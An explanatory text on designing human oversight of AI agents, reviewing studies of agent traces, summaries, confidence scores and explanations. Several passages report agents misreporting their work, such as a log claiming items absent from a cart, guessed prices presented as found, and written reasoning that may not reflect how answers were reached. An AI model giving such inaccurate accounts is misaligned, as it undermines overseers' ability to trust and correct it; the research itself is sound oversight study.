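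Whether an action can be undone matters most when deciding if an AI system should ask first or let people review the action later. Claude Code lets its agent read files without asking permission and edit files within a project without a check by a classifier, because developers can review the edits and restore earlier versions. The classifier checks riskier actions, such as running commands or changing files outside the project. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve. It includes sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, and a leaked password can't reliably be taken back.

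An alert that interrupts the overseer can prevent harm only if she has time to respond. If an agent could do serious damage in two seconds and she needs two minutes, the software has to block the action itself or hold it until she answers. Holding an action is safe only if delay does no harm, which is true of deleting a database but not of adjusting an insulin pump. When neither blocking nor holding is safe, people can only oversee the limits that engineers set in advance, as with a car's fuel injection.

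It is harder to decide when to alert the overseer if the possible harm is severe but the evidence for it is weak. Missing a real case could be serious, but there may be thousands of similar actions a day, and people who get a prompt for each would learn to approve them without checking. The designer can collect more evidence automatically before involving anyone, as Claude Code's second stage does. Another option is to make the action reversible. If deleted files remain recoverable for 30 days, most deletions can go into a review queue, and the overseer needs to approve only the permanent ones.

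Designers should review these choices as evidence builds up, but past approvals can mislead them. If overseers have approved all of the last 1,000 prompts of one kind, that doesn't show the prompt is safe to remove. Even if they read every one carefully and none of the actions was dangerous, the true rate of dangerous actions could still be as high as three in 1,000. If they approved them without reading, some of the 1,000 actions may have been dangerous. Before removing the prompt, the designer can ask someone to recheck a sample of the approved actions when no agent is waiting for an answer.

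## Raw records, summaries and levels of detail

A reviewer who rechecks an approved action needs an account of what the AI agent did. The agent's trace is the fullest account, but when the agent has worked for hours, the trace is too long for most people to read, so designers usually show a summary first. The summary is quick to read but may leave out the step that went wrong.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), from the US research institute Data & Society, describes a "goal-plan-execution gap" in AI agents. An agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and either step can fail. The agent may misread what the user wanted, or it may have a sound plan and lose track of a key decision halfway through. A run that looks successful may have only partly succeeded, because agents sometimes cut corners to finish. A reviewer needs to see the goal, the result and the steps between them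 to tell how the agent got there and whether its actions served the goal.

### Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy

Control-room designers faced a similar problem long before AI agents existed. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people diagnose faults in technical systems, proposed describing a system at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical appearance. The table applies this scheme, called the abstraction hierarchy, to a plant that supplies hot water and to an AI agent that pays a company's invoices.

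| Level | What it describes | Hot-water plant | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system is for | Supply enough water at the right temperature | Pay suppliers what the company owes, on time |
| Abstract function | The balances and priorities behind the purpose | Water and energy entering, leaving and stored | Money paid out against the value of approved deliveries |
| General function | The processes that do the work | Pumping, heating, storing | Reading invoices, matching them to orders, checking for duplicates, paying |
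| Physical function | What each component does, and its present state | A pump running at 60% of capacity | The text-recognition tool, the order database, the bank connection and the result of each request |
| Physical form | Appearance, location and condition | Where the pump stands and whether it leaks | The scanned pages, log entries and files as stored |

Each level is the means of achieving the level above it. The level above an item shows why the item is there, and the level below shows how the system achieves it. For example, the plant runs a pump to move water, and it moves water to keep the tank in balance.

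An ordinary summary groups small steps into larger ones, but it still describes steps. Rasmussen treated this grouping of parts into wholes as a separate dimension from abstraction. "The agent processed 212 invoices" is much shorter than 212 log entries, but it still describes activity, and a reader couldn't tell from it whether the company paid what it owed.

In 1992, Kim Vicente and Rasmussen set out ecological interface design, a design method based on the hierarchy. The display should show the limits that the work itself imposes, so that an operator can see when something has broken them. For example, if more water flows into a tank than out of it and the level still falls, water is escaping somewhere. With separate readings, the operator has to work this out. An ecological display might draw inflow and outflow as the two ends of a line whose slope shows how the level should be changing,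 so a level that moves the other way stands out.

The method has three requirements. Operators should be able to act directly on what they see, each cue should correspond consistently to one limit in the system, and the display should represent the whole hierarchy so that operators can reason about faults nobody foresaw. The last requirement matters most for oversight, because an alarm covers a fault its designer anticipated, but a balance that doesn't add up can also reveal faults the designer didn't anticipate.

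In 1996, Pawlak and Vicente compared two displays for controlling a simulated plant with water reservoirs. One showed only the state of the physical components, and the other also showed the higher functional levels. Both groups of participants controlled the plant about equally well in normal operation. When a fault occurred, the group that saw the functional levels detected it sooner and diagnosed it more accurately.

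A water plant obeys conservation laws that engineers know in advance, but most AI tasks have no rules this strict. Payments are an exception, because they have to balance against deliveries. For a market report, the designer may have to use a weaker rule, such as requiring a source for every figure.

### One error at five levels

Suppose the invoice agent reports at the end of a run that it has matched and paid all 212 invoices. The head of finance, who supervises the process, sees two totals on her screen. The bank paid out €184,300 and the warehouse approved deliveries worth €181,600, so the company has paid €2,700 too much. She can tell from the totals that something is wrong without reading the log. When she selects the difference, the software shows the only payment with no delivery of its own, which went to a packaging supplier.

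The accounts clerk, who operates the system day to day, opens that payment and reads the record of the processes behind it. The supplier sent the same invoice twice, by email and by post. The duplicate check compares invoice numbers and passed both copies because one number ended in a zero and the other in the letter O. The clerk can now ask for the money back and hold the other scanned invoices.

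The engineer starts from the failed check and opens the text-recognition tool's output, where the zero has become a letter. The next link down leads to the scanned page, which has a smudge over the last digit. The engineer searches for other invoice numbers with letters in unlikely places, then changes the check to compare the supplier, date and amount as well. The engineer can also follow the links upward to see that this misread character cost €2,700, although in most fields such an error would hardly matter.

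All three people use the same chain of records but start at different points in it. The balance revealed the error because both totals came from outside the agent. If the software had calculated the amount owed by adding up the invoices the agent had marked as matched, the duplicate would have appeared on both sides and the difference would have been zero. The balance would not reveal a payment of the right amount to the wrong bank account, because both totals would stay the same.

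Researchers have only recently begun to study how the level of abstraction affects people who supervise AI. Ranjani Narayanan and Karen Feigh's *Designing for Oversight* (2026) examines how AI dependency and information abstraction together affect human supervision of decision-making teams. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a supervisor who sees only high-level information has less to check the AI against and so has to depend on it more.

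*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) describes a related series of experiments. When people worked with an AI that always gave the right advice, information about the decision's context brought their picture of the situation closer to the AI's, and they agreed with it more often. Later work used an imperfect AI and presented the context at higher and lower levels of abstraction. People maintained their task performance, shared awareness of the situation and trust whichever level they saw. Designers may therefore have some freedom in choosing the level, as long as they keep the information people need. However, people who agree more with an imperfect AI can also accept more of its mistakes, so agreement is a poor measure of oversight.

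### What people find in an agent's trace

Research on agents' traces shows that necessary detail is easily lost. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an agent that works in a web browser. Its basic trace contains the agent's plan, a description of each action, short summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer.

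In the first study, participants oversaw three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct figure. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price.

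The trace contained most of the information, but participants found it wordy, repetitive and hard to get back into after looking away. Many went straight to the final answer and opened the trace only if something looked odd. An estimated ticket price doesn't look odd, so it wouldn't prompt them to open the trace.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand and asked participants whether a finished answer was correct. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification gave a checklist of conditions for a correct answer and a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants could also open the full trace.

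| Display | Wrong answers that participants judged correctly | Average time per task, right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages that mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps without showing whether the agent carried each one out properly. In Rasmussen's terms, the flowchart groups actions together, while the specification moves up a level and describes what the actions were supposed to achieve. That would explain the ranking, but so might differences in task difficulty, because each display was used with its own three tasks. Several people found the specification disconnected from what the agent had done, and they opened the full trace more often with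 it than with the other displays.

The third study tested a redesign built around the specification. It kept the full trace and highlighted the relevant passages and parts of the screenshots. Below the trace were a short summary of the agent's path, a list of requirements and a list of assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or assumption showed the text and screenshots behind it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the basic trace and four with the redesign. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the next table are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

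| Measure | Basic trace | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when the participant caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

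People using the redesign caught errors about 40 seconds faster, but they didn't catch more of them. They made two more correct judgements overall, both on the half of the answers that were right. Two people using the basic trace had each rejected one of those answers.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the basic trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a right one, so a manager could have used that doubt to pick cases for a second review. That difference disappeared with the redesign.

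A larger study could overturn any of these results. The confidence intervals for the effects on accuracy and time all include zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence about wrong answers only just excludes it. Participants could also use the browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday work.

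The ticks are a plausible cause of the extra confidence. The researchers placed them according to the agent's trace, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a green tick. A row of ticks looks like the result of an inspection, but these only showed what the agent had claimed.

### Finding a fact and finding an error

A faster display may help people look things up without helping them judge the work. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool with several views of the same agent run. A timeline shows how long the agent spent on each part of its work, an activity feed separates its reasoning from its actions, and two more detailed views show the commands it ran and its individual requests to the AI model.

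In a test of AgentGUI, eight participants answered questions about two runs, one shown in AgentGUI and one in the agent's standard dashboard. They averaged 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. Without one score of 50%, the dashboard's average score would be about 84%.

The statistical test calculates how often chance would produce a difference this large if each participant's result were equally likely to favour either tool. With eight people there are 256 possible patterns, so the smallest p-value the test can give is 2 in 256, or about 0.008. The p-value for time was 0.023, or 6 in 256. That is reasonable evidence that these eight people were faster for a reason other than luck. The result gives only a rough idea of how much time other people would save, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their participants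 were few and rather alike.

Participants were also asked to locate facts, such as how the agent had spent its time or what files it had produced, and were given guidance on where to look. A reviewer has to decide whether the work is right, and may not know which fact to look for. Someone could find the ticket price in the aquarium trace within seconds without realising that the agent had made it up.

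### What summaries lose

The average for the CT tool understated a problem with the new scanner. An average can also hide a problem completely when changes in different groups cancel out. In the hiring example by Gaube and colleagues, technicians watch for shifts in the AI's suitability ratings among subgroups of applicants. Suppose 900 applicants speak English as their first language, 100 don't, and ratings average 70% in both groups. After a software update, the larger group averages 71% and the smaller one 61%. The overall average stays at 70%, because a gain of one point for 900 people offsets a loss of nine points for 100. A technician who sees only the overall average has no reason to investigate. Separate averages for each group would show the change, although they wouldn't prove that the new ratings are unfair, since the applicants themselves may have changed.

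The designer has to choose the groups before calculating the averages, and no summary can include every possible grouping. Keeping the individual records lets people regroup them later, for example by audio quality after they discover a problem with the transcription.

Summaries of an agent's work also tend to leave out what the agent didn't do. Another task in the first Magentic-UI study was to find every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, and five of the ten attempts failed. In most of the failures, the agent never scrolled down to the recipes in the appetizer section. A trace lists actions, so it has no entry for a page the agent didn't read. Participants in the later studies wanted to know which sources the agent had skipped and what it had looked for without success. One said they could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

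More detail doesn't help if all of it comes from the agent. In a third task, ordering a pizza, one participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have helped, because the log was wrong.

An agent's account of its work is still useful because it is often right and shows a reviewer where to look. But like a CT tool's confidence score, it isn't independent evidence. The same error that led the invoice agent to pay one invoice twice also led it to report that it had matched every invoice. To confirm an outcome, a reviewer needs a record that the agent didn't write, such as the contents of the cart, the bank statement or the files on the disk.

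Zhao and colleagues tried a version of this with software. They asked agents to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient's records. A second AI model, called the manager, then turned the task into a list of criteria and looked for evidence in both the trace and the agent's folder. With one of the smaller models, a single audit raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% over 50 runs. The manager found that files were missing, probably because that agent had tried to save some of them to a forbidden location. The score counted only whether the files existed, so the experiment can't show whether such an audit would also catch a file with the wrong contents.

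### Summaries that link back to the record

If a trace is too long for a single summary, software can summarise it in stages. Suppose an agent spends two days moving a company's data to a new system and leaves 6,000 log entries. The software divides them into 120 segments of 50 entries, and a language model writes a paragraph about each. The model then condenses every 12 paragraphs into one section, and the ten sections into a single page. Each sentence links to the text it came from, so a supervisor who finds a surprising sentence on the page can trace it to a section, then a paragraph, then the original log entry.

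Each stage can drop important details. If each of three stages independently keeps a detail 90% of the time, the detail reaches the top page only 73% of the time. The model can also introduce statements that the entries don't support, and these need different checks from omissions.

To find unsupported statements, a reviewer picks sentences at random and follows their links. If 5% of the sentences lack proper support, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance. An AI model can do a first pass, since comparing one sentence with one log entry is much easier than finding errors in a whole trace. People should still check some of its results, especially if the same model wrote the summary, because it may misread an entry the same way twice.

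Reviewers can't find an omission by following links down from a summary, because the summary has no link to an event it leaves out. They have to start with entries in the log and check whether the levels above mention the important ones. Most entries in a random sample will be trivial, so it makes sense to start with deletions, payments and changes to access rights. Better still, ordinary software can copy every action of those kinds from the log onto the top page without using a language model. This makes the page longer, but a model can no longer omit an event such as the deletion of a database.

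The links are useful only if the records they lead to are reliable. In the air traffic control example by Gaube and colleagues, fault investigators have logs that nobody can alter and tools for replaying an incident. An agent's overseers need something similar. If the agent can edit its own log, a link may lead to an altered record. If the company deletes screenshots after a week but keeps the summary for a year, a link may lead to nothing. A web page can also change after the agent reads it, so the system should save a copy of what the agent saw at the time.

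It also helps to mark sentences for which the software found no source. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did something similar when they gave requirements with missing evidence a different symbol from those that the evidence contradicted. A participant in their second study had praised the specification for showing what the agent seemed unable to find, and felt that the other two displays conveyed confidence when there wasn't any.

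### Agents' written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the trace often includes it. This reasoning can alert a reviewer to problems that the actions don't reveal. For example, an agent may enter the same ticket price in a calculation whether it copied the price from a website or estimated it. If the agent wrote that it couldn't find the price and would assume a typical one, the reviewer knows which figure to check.

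Written reasoning has the same weakness as the agent's other accounts of its work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research showing that AI models' explanations may not reflect how they actually reached their answers. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become a less dependable signal for its newest model.

Overseers can still use the reasoning if they treat worrying and reassuring passages differently. If the agent writes that it guessed a price, they have good reason to check that price, though some of these will be false alarms. A statement that it verified every price doesn't justify skipping the check, because the agent could write that whether or not the prices were right. A company that moves to a new model also has to reassess how well the written reasoning matches the agent's actions, by comparing the reasoning with other software's records of those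 actions.

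## How verdicts, confidence scores, explanations and evidence change judgement

Software can present a finding to an overseer in several forms, including an agent's written reasoning. For example, if an AI system has checked whether a sentence is true, the screen can show its verdict, a confidence score, an explanation, or only the sources it found. Each form leaves the overseer a different amount to judge for herself, so she may decide differently depending on which she sees, even though the system did the same work.

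An overseer can err by accepting an AI's wrong advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting its right advice (under-reliance). A display that makes people trust the AI more tends to reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance. These effects can cancel out in an average, so researchers have to measure accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied people who check facts in AI-written text. They first tested which sentences people should check, and then what the AI should show them.

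### Sending doubtful cases to people

The study used 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini had written in real conversations. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the correct answer. An AI rater checked the same sentences. It split each one into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted attempts. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of attempts that produced it became the confidence score. Since the AI answered only "accurate" or "inaccurate", the score runs from 0.5 to 1.

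The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for people recruited through Prolific. Taking the majority verdict of the five or six people who rated each sentence raised human accuracy to 80.6%, or 84.7% according to the paper's appendix.

The AI did much worse when its confidence was low, so involving people helped, even though those averages seem to give no reason to do so. On the 280 sentences with a confidence score of 0.62 or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. When the researchers used the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

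The percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors in total, about 111 of them in the 280 doubtful sentences. People made about 80 errors on the same sentences, so routing these to people reduced the total to about 205. This was a good use of people's time, because 15% of the sentences contained nearly half of the AI's errors. The other 125 or so errors were in sentences where the AI was more confident, and nobody rechecked those. An organisation that routes cases this way still needs another method of finding confident errors, such as rechecking a random sample.

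Routing by confidence works only if the AI's accuracy falls with its confidence score and people's accuracy falls less. Both conditions held here. But Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the benefit, so the gain would probably be smaller on new sentences. The exact threshold may not matter much, because routing at a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

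### Nine kinds of assistance

The researchers then asked whether the AI could help people with the doubtful sentences, even though it was less accurate than people on those sentences. They divided raters from the same pool into ten groups of about 72, spreading those who had taken part in the first experiment evenly across the groups. One group worked without assistance, and the other nine each saw a different selection of the AI's work.

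One example in the paper is the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. The search results were a list of web pages with short extracts. The evidence was quotations that the AI selected from them, including one that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and another that 100 g of strawberries contains 58.8 mg. In its reasoning, the AI compared the two figures. The verdict was "accurate", with confidence shown as "high (95%)".

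The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 doubtful sentences. "Better" and "worse" mark differences from the unassisted group that are unlikely to be due to chance. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7%, no clear change |
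| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3%, better | 64.0%, no clear change | 73.3%, better |
| Reasoning or confidence without a verdict (two versions) | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86%, better | About 45%, worse | 69.8%, no clear change |
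| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84%, better | Worse | No clear change |
| Debate: two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9%, no clear change |

Showing evidence, reasoning and verdicts together produced both the largest gain in accuracy when the AI was right, about 15 points, and the largest loss when it was wrong, about 16 points. A designer who looked only at the last column would think this display had little effect.

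Raters had only two possible answers, so they could make the same mistake as the AI without relying on it. Unassisted raters, who did not see the AI's work, did so on 38.5% of the sentences the AI got wrong. Showing evidence, reasoning and verdicts raised the figure to about 55%, and only that increase can be due to the display.

The debate avoided over-reliance but didn't help when the AI was right. Raters may have ignored it, since it contained twice as much text as the next longest display. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides, so a version with that training might work better.

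Evidence was the only kind of assistance that clearly raised accuracy overall, but this result is less certain than the table may suggest. The p-value was 0.023, and the researchers compared nine kinds of assistance with the same unassisted group. If none of them had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 could be as high as 37%. Evidence was also clearly better than only two of the other displays, the debate and the verdict with confidence. The difference between "worse" and "no clear change" can also be small. One display listed as "no clear change" lowered accuracy almost as much as the verdict with confidence, which is listed as "worse".

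### Why quoted evidence misled people less

The evidence display saved raters the time of finding good sources but left the conclusion to them. Even if the AI misjudged what the two vitamin C figures implied, the figures could still be correct, and a rater could use them to reach the right answer. A wrong verdict gives the rater no such information. The software had also checked that each quotation matched the search results word for word.

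Jain and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but didn't test it. They sorted sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, without checking whether the evidence behind each verdict was sound.

The AI's selection of quotations seems to have mattered, because unselected search results had no clear effect and took raters longest to work through. Selection could also introduce a hidden bias. If the AI quotes only sources that support a claim, a rater may conclude that no others exist, unless she opens the full search results.

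The advantage of evidence over verdicts also depends on how often the AI is wrong, and it was wrong on four in ten of the sentences routed to people. If the effects in the table stayed the same on easier sentences, evidence with reasoning and verdicts would produce more correct answers than evidence alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some other displays beat evidence at higher confidence levels. But that would be a poor reason to show overseers the verdict, because the extra correct answers come from people agreeing with an AI that was already right, and overseers are there for the cases where it is wrong.

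Neither warnings nor a bonus solved the problem. The introduction and the screen both warned raters that the AI could make mistakes. The researchers also repeated part of the experiment with a bonus equal to an hour's pay for raters who got at least 80% right. On sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unassisted accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, so people could do better if they tried harder. But raters offered the bonus still did significantly worse on those sentences when they saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts than without them.

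### How practice removed the benefit

To combine evidence with routing, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence display. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 doubtful sentences, and their majority votes were right on 84.5%. Using those votes for the doubtful sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unassisted raters.

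Some of that increase probably came from practice, because the unassisted ratings came from the first round and the researchers opened this round to everyone who had taken part before. In a later round, experienced raters reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence. Experience alone could therefore account for about half of the two-point increase, but the comparison is rough because the later round had fewer votes per sentence.

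By the later round, unassisted individuals' accuracy on the doubtful sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Showing evidence alone no longer made a measurable difference. Showing evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence together now lowered accuracy to 70.0%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance.

A likely reason is that the raters improved and the AI didn't. Its accuracy on these sentences was still 60.5%, so the raters' lead over it had grown from about 7 points to nearly 14. When they disagreed with it, they were now more likely to be right, so deferring to it would lower their accuracy more. The researchers compared groups from the same pool and did not follow each rater's progress, so some of the apparent improvement may come from weaker raters dropping out. Either way, a display that helped one set of raters did not help a more capable set, and an organisation whose overseers gain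 experience should expect the same.

### When explanations help people catch errors

Earlier studies had already cast doubt on whether explanations help people notice an AI's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked 1,626 people to judge the sentiment of beer or book reviews, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI that helped them was about as accurate as an average person. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlights of the words that had most influenced the AI were right 88% of the time, so the explanation did not improve accuracy.

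The explanations did change people's behaviour, however. For the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could recognise the AI's mistakes in those reviews without help.

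Bansal and colleagues also noticed a flaw in older studies that had reported benefits. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was 87% accurate. When the AI is that much more accurate than the person, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they never check its answers. Such a study can't show that explanations help people oversee an AI.

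*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for hiring decisions. In five experiments, 1,403 students and human resources employees each reviewed 16 CVs and judged whether the applicants met the criteria for a job. The advice was right for three-quarters of the CVs. Compared with people who got no advice, participants did 3 to 8 percentage points better when the advice was correct and 9 to 12 points worse when it was incorrect. On average, incorrect advice lowered performance about twice as much as correct advice raised it, so the advice had to be right about two-thirds of the time for the gains to offset the losses.

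Three of the experiments added explanations, either a heatmap that coloured the words important to the AI's advice or a chart showing how far the applicant met each criterion. Neither kind of explanation reduced over-reliance. In the first experiment, participants who followed wrong advice rated its quality about as highly as those who followed right advice, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't have exposed the problem.

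Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, attribute many of these failures to the effort of checking. People can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer or simply accept it. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, many will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

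They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some participants also saw its path drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, it reduced over-reliance. Following a line and looking for a wall is much quicker than solving a maze of that size. In later experiments, over-reliance fell more when explanations were easier to follow, and also fell when correct answers earned more money.

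Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found the opposite pattern, with explanations reducing over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. The difference probably lies in what the explanations allowed people to check. Anyone can see that a path through a wall in a maze is wrong, even without knowing the right exit. Zhang and colleagues' feature-based explanations showed what influenced the AI. To judge whether those influences led to the right answer, a person may need to know the answer already, as the title suggests. The explanations would then be hard to use on difficult decisions, where people need the most help.

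A heatmap on a CT scan has the same limitation. It shows the radiologist which bright patch the tool reacted to, but she still has to decide whether the patch is blood or a harmless calcification. A link to the patient's scan from last year would make that decision easier, because a patch that looked the same then is unlikely to be a fresh bleed.

Explanations can work well for people who know enough to test them. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* that explanations improved performance. They started from the premise that people who don't know how an AI reached a prediction can't easily check it against their own knowledge of the field.

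Expertise also made a difference in two experiments on diagnosing skin conditions with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The lay people tended to trust the AI's advice even when it was wrong, while the physicians were more likely to notice its mistakes, Adam Zewe reported in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* for MIT News. Xuhai Xu and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

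An explanation can also be wrong when the AI's advice is right, and vice versa. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of textual and visual explanations, found that people did better when the explanation and the advice were both correct or both incorrect. A faulty explanation of a right answer made them doubt it, and a correct explanation of a wrong answer led them to accept it. In the maze experiments, the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong path, but this isn't guaranteed with real AI systems. A CT tool might correctly highlight a tumour but label it a bleed, and the accurate highlight would make the wrong label more believable.

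### More information and more confidence

Extra information can make people more confident in their decisions without improving those decisions. The psychologist Stuart Oskamp showed this in 1965 by giving psychologists and students a patient's life story in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the patient and estimated how many they had got right. Guessing would have given an accuracy of 20%. Their accuracy rose only from 26% after the first instalment to 28% after the last, while their confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

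Paul Slovic found a similar pattern in the early 1970s among experienced handicappers, who predict the results of horse races. They made predictions with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information about the horses, starting with those they considered most useful. Their accuracy stayed about the same while their confidence kept rising.

Slovic's handicappers had their best information first, so the rest may have added little that was new. Similarly, people may add charts and scores to an overseer's screen after an incident, but much of this information overlaps with signals already there. If the overseer counts overlapping signals as independent evidence, she has another reason to be overconfident.

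An overseer's higher confidence matters even if her decisions stay the same, because she uses her doubts to decide when to ask a colleague or look again. A radiologist who is sure of a wrong reading will sign the report without the second opinion she might have sought if she were unsure. Jain and colleagues asked their raters how confident they were in each answer but left those ratings out of the analysis, so we can't tell from the study whether the fuller displays also made raters surer of their mistakes.

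### Asking for the overseer's judgement first

The order in which people see information can affect their judgement. In the DeepMind study, the AI's work appeared above the sentence, so raters could read its verdict before they formed a view. A designer could instead ask overseers for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

Recording a person's answer before showing them the AI's makes over-reliance easier to measure. Suppose a radiologist wrongly reports no bleed on a CT scan after an AI tool found none. If she had recorded a bleed before seeing the tool's result, that result led her to abandon a correct answer. If she had already recorded no bleed, the tool didn't change her answer. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) uses this method, judging each decision by the person's first answer, the AI's suggestion and the person's final answer.

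Asking people for their own answer before they see advice is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which make people think before they accept the advice. The evidence that it improves decisions is mixed. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such methods reduced over-reliance on wrong predictions but also made people reject more correct ones. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that chooses the display its staff prefer may pick a worse one.

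Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, identify another weakness of having people answer first. They still receive a finished conclusion and have to work backwards to see how the AI could have reached it, and they may hold on to their own first answer. The paper describes an alternative in which the AI gives evidence for and against each possibility while the person is still thinking, and makes no recommendation. In another, software asks questions that prompt people to reconsider their reasoning. The argument is conceptual and the paper reports no experiment, but the DeepMind result for evidence without a verdict gives the first alternative some support.

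Answering first also takes time. A radiologist already has to read the scan, so recording her impression before the flag appears adds a few seconds. An air traffic controller with a collision warning doesn't have those seconds and should see the warning at once.

### Percentages and frequencies

A confidence score can mislead people even if they see it at the right moment. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* compares three ways of showing one. The first is the AI's raw score, such as 82%. The second is a calibrated percentage, adjusted to match how often the AI is right in similar cases, which might be 72% for the same prediction. The third gives the calibrated figure as a frequency, such as "the AI gets about 72 out of 100 similar cases right". The raw score has no frequency version because it doesn't correspond to an actual success rate.

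The researchers expected frequencies to be easier to interpret. With a frequency, the overseer knows what is being counted, while a bare "72%" could be the AI's accuracy, the probability of a disease or the strength of a pattern in an image. Frequencies also remove the confusion caused by scales that start at 50%, like those of the Würzburg CT tool and DeepMind's AI rater. "Right in about 58 of 100 similar cases" is much harder to misread than a score of 58%, provided someone has checked the figure against past cases.

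Frequencies also help overseers interpret alerts. An overseer who hears that monitoring software catches 95% of bad actions may assume that an alert is 95% likely to be real. In the earlier example of an organisation whose agents take 10,000 actions a day, the software could instead show her that about 9 of the last 200 alerts were real, so she can judge how likely a new alert is to be real.

People may respond differently to the same score, whatever its format. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, some participants said they trusted the AI only when its confidence was above a certain level. Most set that level between 80% and 100%, but one set it at 65%. Overseers with different cut-offs could treat the same output differently, so an organisation that wants consistent decisions has to tell them how to respond to a given score.

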